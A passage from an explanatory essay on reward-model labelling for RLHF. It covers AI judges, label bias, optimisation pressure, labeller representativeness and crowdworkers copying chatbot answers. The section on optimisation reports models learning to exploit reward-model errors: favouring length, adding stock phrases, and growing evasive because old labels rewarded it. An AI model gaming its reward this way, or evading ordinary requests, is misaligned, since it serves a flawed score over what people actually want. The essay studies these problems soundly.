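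Candès and colleagues did not test the method on preference data, where it would probably save less human labelling. People agree with each other on only 73 to 77 percent of comparisons in the summary data that Lee and colleagues used. If the correct label is whatever one particular person would say, an AI can rarely be 95 percent sure of it, so people would have to label nearly every pair.

The guarantee limits the number of errors but not their direction. The AI made all the remaining errors with relatively high confidence, and they may well have something in common. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 50 percent of comparisons, and 5 percent of the labels are wrong, all in favour of the longer answer. The labels will then favour the longer answer 55 percent of the time, and a model trained on them will learn to favour length. If the errors were random, the figure would stay at 50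 percent. A team that plans to train on the data should therefore also check whether the errors in the experts' random sample are related to features such as length.

### How optimisation finds the errors

So far the answers have been fixed, but during training the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers to a request, and the reward model scores each one with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero, so human labels on a random sample of the answers would lead to little correction. But the answer with the highest score is the one with the largest error, which is 2.5 on average. In Meng's identity, choosing that answer creates a correlation of about 0.25 between being chosen and the error. This is 50 times as large as the correlation for Trump's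 supporters in 2016, and it comes entirely from the selection.

If the answers differ in quality, choosing by score still helps. When quality has a standard deviation of 1 and both quality and errors follow normal distributions, the best-scored of 100 answers looks like this on average:

| Standard deviation of errors | Score | True quality | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
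| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The chosen answer is better than average in every row, and choosing from more answers would improve it further. Independent errors of this kind make optimisation less effective but not harmful. Optimisation becomes harmful when it keeps increasing an error, for example if the reward model still adds points for length after answers have become too long for people.

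Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their assistant for too long on the partly AI-labelled reward model. It became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The assistant trained only on human labels had problems too. Its harmlessness ratings fell late in training, probably because it had learned to be increasingly evasive, which the old labels rewarded. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on human labels and the model trained on AI labels both wrote longer answers than the starting model, but people still preferred their answers after an adjustment for length.

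The reward model also becomes less reliable as training changes the answers, because it normally learns from the starting model's answers. Lee and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by having PaLM 2 Extra-Small score each new answer directly during training. People preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model. But direct scoring also avoids any loss of information from training a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging the new answers more reliably. Direct scoring doesn't remove the judge's own biases either.

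Using people to measure the problem is expensive, so researchers often simulate it. They use a large "gold" reward model in place of people and train a smaller one to imitate it, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. They can then compare the two models' scores at every stage of training. This measures errors in the imitation, but not any biases in the gold model itself.

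### Fresh human labels during training

The most direct way to keep human labels relevant is to collect new ones as the model changes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this as repeatedly refining the reward model with the updated language model and additional human feedback.

Suppose an AI judge overstates the new model's win rate by 3 points after the first round of training and by 12 points after the fourth, because the model has learned to write longer responses. Subtracting the original 3 points would still leave the final estimate 9 points too high. If the judge and people disagree on a quarter of pairs, 400 fresh human comparisons would measure the new bias with a standard error of about 2.5 points. At $1.30 each, they would cost $520. The team could also use these labels to update the correction in the training loss, but it would need more labels to find many separate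 biases.

The cheaper alternative is to reweight the old labels. Xia and colleagues multiply each human-labelled pair's correction by how many times more likely the current model is to write those two answers than the old model was. In principle, this makes the old sample represent the new answers, as inverse-probability weighting makes volunteers represent a population. But the weights can become very large. If the current model gives each word of a 300-word answer a 1 percent higher probability than the old model did, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as likely (1.01^300). For a pair of such answers the weight is about 390, so a few old pairs can dominate the correction. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answers that the old model never wrote.

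Xia and colleagues also tested this kind of reweighting with a second method, which generates new answers throughout training and limits extreme weights. On summaries with random label errors, an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to the reference 66 percent of the time without the correction, 72 percent with it and 85 percent when all the labels were correct. Giving the human-labelled part extra weight raised the corrected result from 72 to 78 percent. The remaining gap from training on correct labels was much larger than with the fixed pairs, where the corrected loss came within 2 points. A language model supplied the "human" labels, because people had not labelled the answers generated during training.

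Xu and colleagues found that collecting human labels over several rounds, rather than all at once, improved the reward model's accuracy by up to 4.2 points. The answers in their datasets never changed, so this gain came from choosing better pairs to label. To test directly whether it helps to label the model's new answers as it trains, researchers could give two teams the same number of human comparisons. One team would use them all before training, and the other would spread them over the model's new answers. People would then judge which final model is better.

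## Whom the human labellers represent

Even when items are drawn at random, the people who label them may not be a random sample. Anthropic's public dataset contains 169,352 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that these comparisons came from 115 people.

The number of people matters when people differ. Suppose that people prefer the longer of two answers 55 percent of the time on average, and that this rate has a standard deviation of 15 points from person to person. If J people drawn at random share n randomly chosen pairs between them, the variance of the estimated rate is about

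variance = σ_p²/J + σ_w²/n

where σ_p is the standard deviation between people and σ_w is the standard deviation within one person's labels. The formulas for correcting AI labels contain only the second term. With 1,000 labels from 1,000 people, the standard error is 1.6 points. With 1,000 labels from three contractors it is 8.8 points, and 10,000 labels from the same three would only bring it down to 8.7. Contractors aren't random draws from the population either, so there may also be a bias that the formula leaves out.

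### Facts and preferences

A team doesn't need a representative sample of labellers when the question has a checkable answer. If two answers name different presidents of South Africa, one labeller who looks it up is more useful than a thousand representative people who guess. Differences between labellers on such questions are mostly mistakes, so the team should pay for expertise.

Nobody can look up which of two answers about abortion is better. The share of people who prefer answer A is undefined until someone specifies which people to count. It could differ among US adults, a chatbot's paying users and everyone the chatbot affects, and each figure would be correct for its group.

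The choice can reverse a label. Suppose that 30 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B find a certain comment offensive:

| | Group A | Group B | Find it offensive | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 50% | 55% | Offensive |
| Labellers | 75% | 25% | 42.5% | Not offensive |

Hiring more labellers from this pool makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong label. With five labellers from the pool, the majority calls the comment offensive 36 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for five people from the population. With 101, the figures are about 6 and 84 percent.

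### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The 1,500 participants joined in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a sliding scale.

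The UK and US samples matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. Participants in another 33 country studies came from across the rest of the world. Everyone spoke English and had signed up for paid online tasks, so even the census-matched samples are closer to Pew's opt-in panels than to a probability sample.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, LLaMA 7B fell seven places in Asia and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people could barely separate the top ten models.

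Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. When 100 white US participants chose, the population was better off on average than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. No choice could please most people, because even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a US participant's favourite among the answers on the screen.

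Two larger projects followed. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the UK and US compare 28 models, and weighted the results to census figures. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a change of two or three places can reflect a tiny difference in preference. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should have moved ranks about equally for age, politics and ethnicity, and the larger effect of age is probably real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6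 percent probability of being the best overall, so the choice of population mattered less for first place.

The other project found a problem that better recruitment can't solve, which is that labellers can't show a preference for an answer they aren't offered. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, whom YouGov had recruited to match each country's population. The participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice about a loss. Opinions varied widely in every country, but nearly all of the 21 language models tested, answering in English, leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of a model's four answers expressed traditional values or stressed economic and physical security. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of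 sets that included a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent.

### A constitution from public input

Developers can also ask people for principles instead of comparisons. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the US public what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company supplied 1,002 adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't match them on race. The researchers excluded anyone with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represented, at best, adults who had already read or talked about the technology.

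Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and voted on each other's. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with each one. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement with 95 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other fails with a score of 0.475, even if most participants agree with it.

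*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because the score protects a minority that forms one of the two groups but not one scattered across both. If 10 percent of each group strongly opposes a rule and everyone else supports it, the rule still scores 0.81 and passes.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

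| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | lower in all nine | higher in all nine |

People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution was no closer to either political side, but its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's request for impartiality. A model can therefore follow rules the public chose without answering questions as the public would.

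The study did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. In PRISM, the values participants stated in a survey were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing an answer in conversation, so principles and comparisons from the same people could train different models.

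OpenAI later used public input to check its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. Participants largely agreed with it, and the company changed some rules where they didn't. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

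### Weighting and recruiting labellers

Poststratification works on labellers just as it does on survey respondents. In the two-group example, each label from group A gets a weight of 0.67 and each from group B a weight of 2, which restores the correct 55 percent. The unequal weights make 100 labellers about as informative as 75.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this in training. They simulated a population in which half the people were quicker to call a tweet offensive, and a labeller pool in which only a third were. Duplicating the labels from that third restored the balance. A classifier trained on the adjusted labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on labels from a balanced pool. The adjustment hardly changed its yes-or-no accuracy, because most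 tweets stay on the same side of 50 percent whatever the mix of labellers. For hate speech, which was rarer, the benefit was clear only on ambiguous tweets.

The test was favourable because the researchers knew exactly which type each labeller was. In practice, weights rely on characteristics such as age, so they have the same weakness as in Pew's panels. If only 60 percent of the group B members who do online labelling find the comment offensive, instead of 80 percent, the weighted figure is 45 percent, so the majority label is still wrong.

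Recruiting from a probability panel would address this more directly. In Pew's 2021 comparison, it halved the average error. A team could send each panel member a few random items, so that both the items and the people are random samples. With 1,000 members labelling ten pairs each, the standard error in the length example would be 0.7 points, compared with 8.7 for the same number of labels from three contractors. None of the projects above describes drawing people at random from the whole population.

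Even a probability panel needs a record of who declined, dropped out, skipped items or answered "no preference". In Petrova and colleagues' study, 32 percent of participants aged 18 to 34 rated the models as tied on how well they did the task, compared with 39 percent of those aged 55 and over. Discarding ties, as would happen in many preference datasets, cuts the older group's influence by about 10 percent relative to the younger group's.

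### How much demographics explain

Critics of demographic weighting point out that people in the same group often disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on labeller disagreement, reports that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment, and that adding them to models may bring limited gains. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a finding that race helps to predict disagreement about hate speech, a more charged topic, but gender and education do not.

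By contrast, in the data behind *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), agreement across all labellers was low, but members of many demographic groups agreed well with each other and differed significantly from the majority.

The two findings are compatible, because a characteristic can explain little of the variation between individuals and still shift an average. Suppose that 45 percent of one half of the population and 55 percent of the other prefer answer A. Group membership then explains only 1 percent of the variance in the labels (0.05²/0.25). But if 90 percent of labellers come from the first half, the estimate is 46 percent instead of 50. That four-point error would matter in a close comparison between two models. Weighting would remove it, but not any bias within each half.

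### Answers written by AI

Paid workers may also pass the question to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI for a summarising task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a rate of about a third on Prolific. Asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut the rate by nearly half.

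*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a five-minute survey about drones and privacy run in the summer of 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged people who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted using AI. These made up 8 percent of the sample on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. Each sample had about 50 people, so the Prolific rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29 percent of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

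These rates are for written answers, and most preference labels are clicks. The people Xu and Malkin flagged did worse than others on a multiple-choice question that leading chatbots all answered correctly, so some of them were probably clicking carelessly instead of asking a chatbot. The rate for clicked labels could therefore be quite different.

Copied labels make an AI judge look better than it is, because the team is partly comparing the AI with itself. Suppose the judge prefers the first answer 60 percent of the time and people do so 50 percent of the time, and that the two agree on 75 percent of pairs. If some workers copy the judge's answers, the team sees this:

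| Labels copied from the judge | Measured agreement | Apparent saving in human labels | Error left after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 26% | 0 |
| 8% | 77% | 30% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 83% | 43% | 3.0 |
| 84% | 96% | 84% | 8.4 |

A label copied from the judge has a residual of zero, so the average residual shrinks in proportion to the share of labels that are copied. The correction then removes too little of the judge's bias, and the confidence interval also becomes narrower. Choosing the items at random doesn't help. Workers who use a different model from the judge cause a milder form of the problem, to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

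AI suggestions can shift human labels even when workers aren't cheating. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked people to tag quotes from community discussions by theme, and openly showed some of them GPT-4's suggestions, which didn't save any time. They then scored GPT-4 against the majority label of five people using F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly added tags and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions.

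Software that detects AI-written text can't catch workers who copy an AI's answer by clicking an option. Checking whether workers agree with each other can make matters worse, because those who copy the same model will agree closely. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose checking for agreement that the AI's labels don't explain. They label the items with a popular model and group them by the label it gave. Within each group, they compare how often two workers agree on the same item with how often their answers match across different items. Workers who only copy that model score about zero, because they give the same answer to every item in a group. Workers who read the items score higher if their judgements share something the model misses. The method worked well against simulated workers who copied or guessed some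 of their answers, but it is less reliable when the copied answers come from a different model, or when workers form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's.
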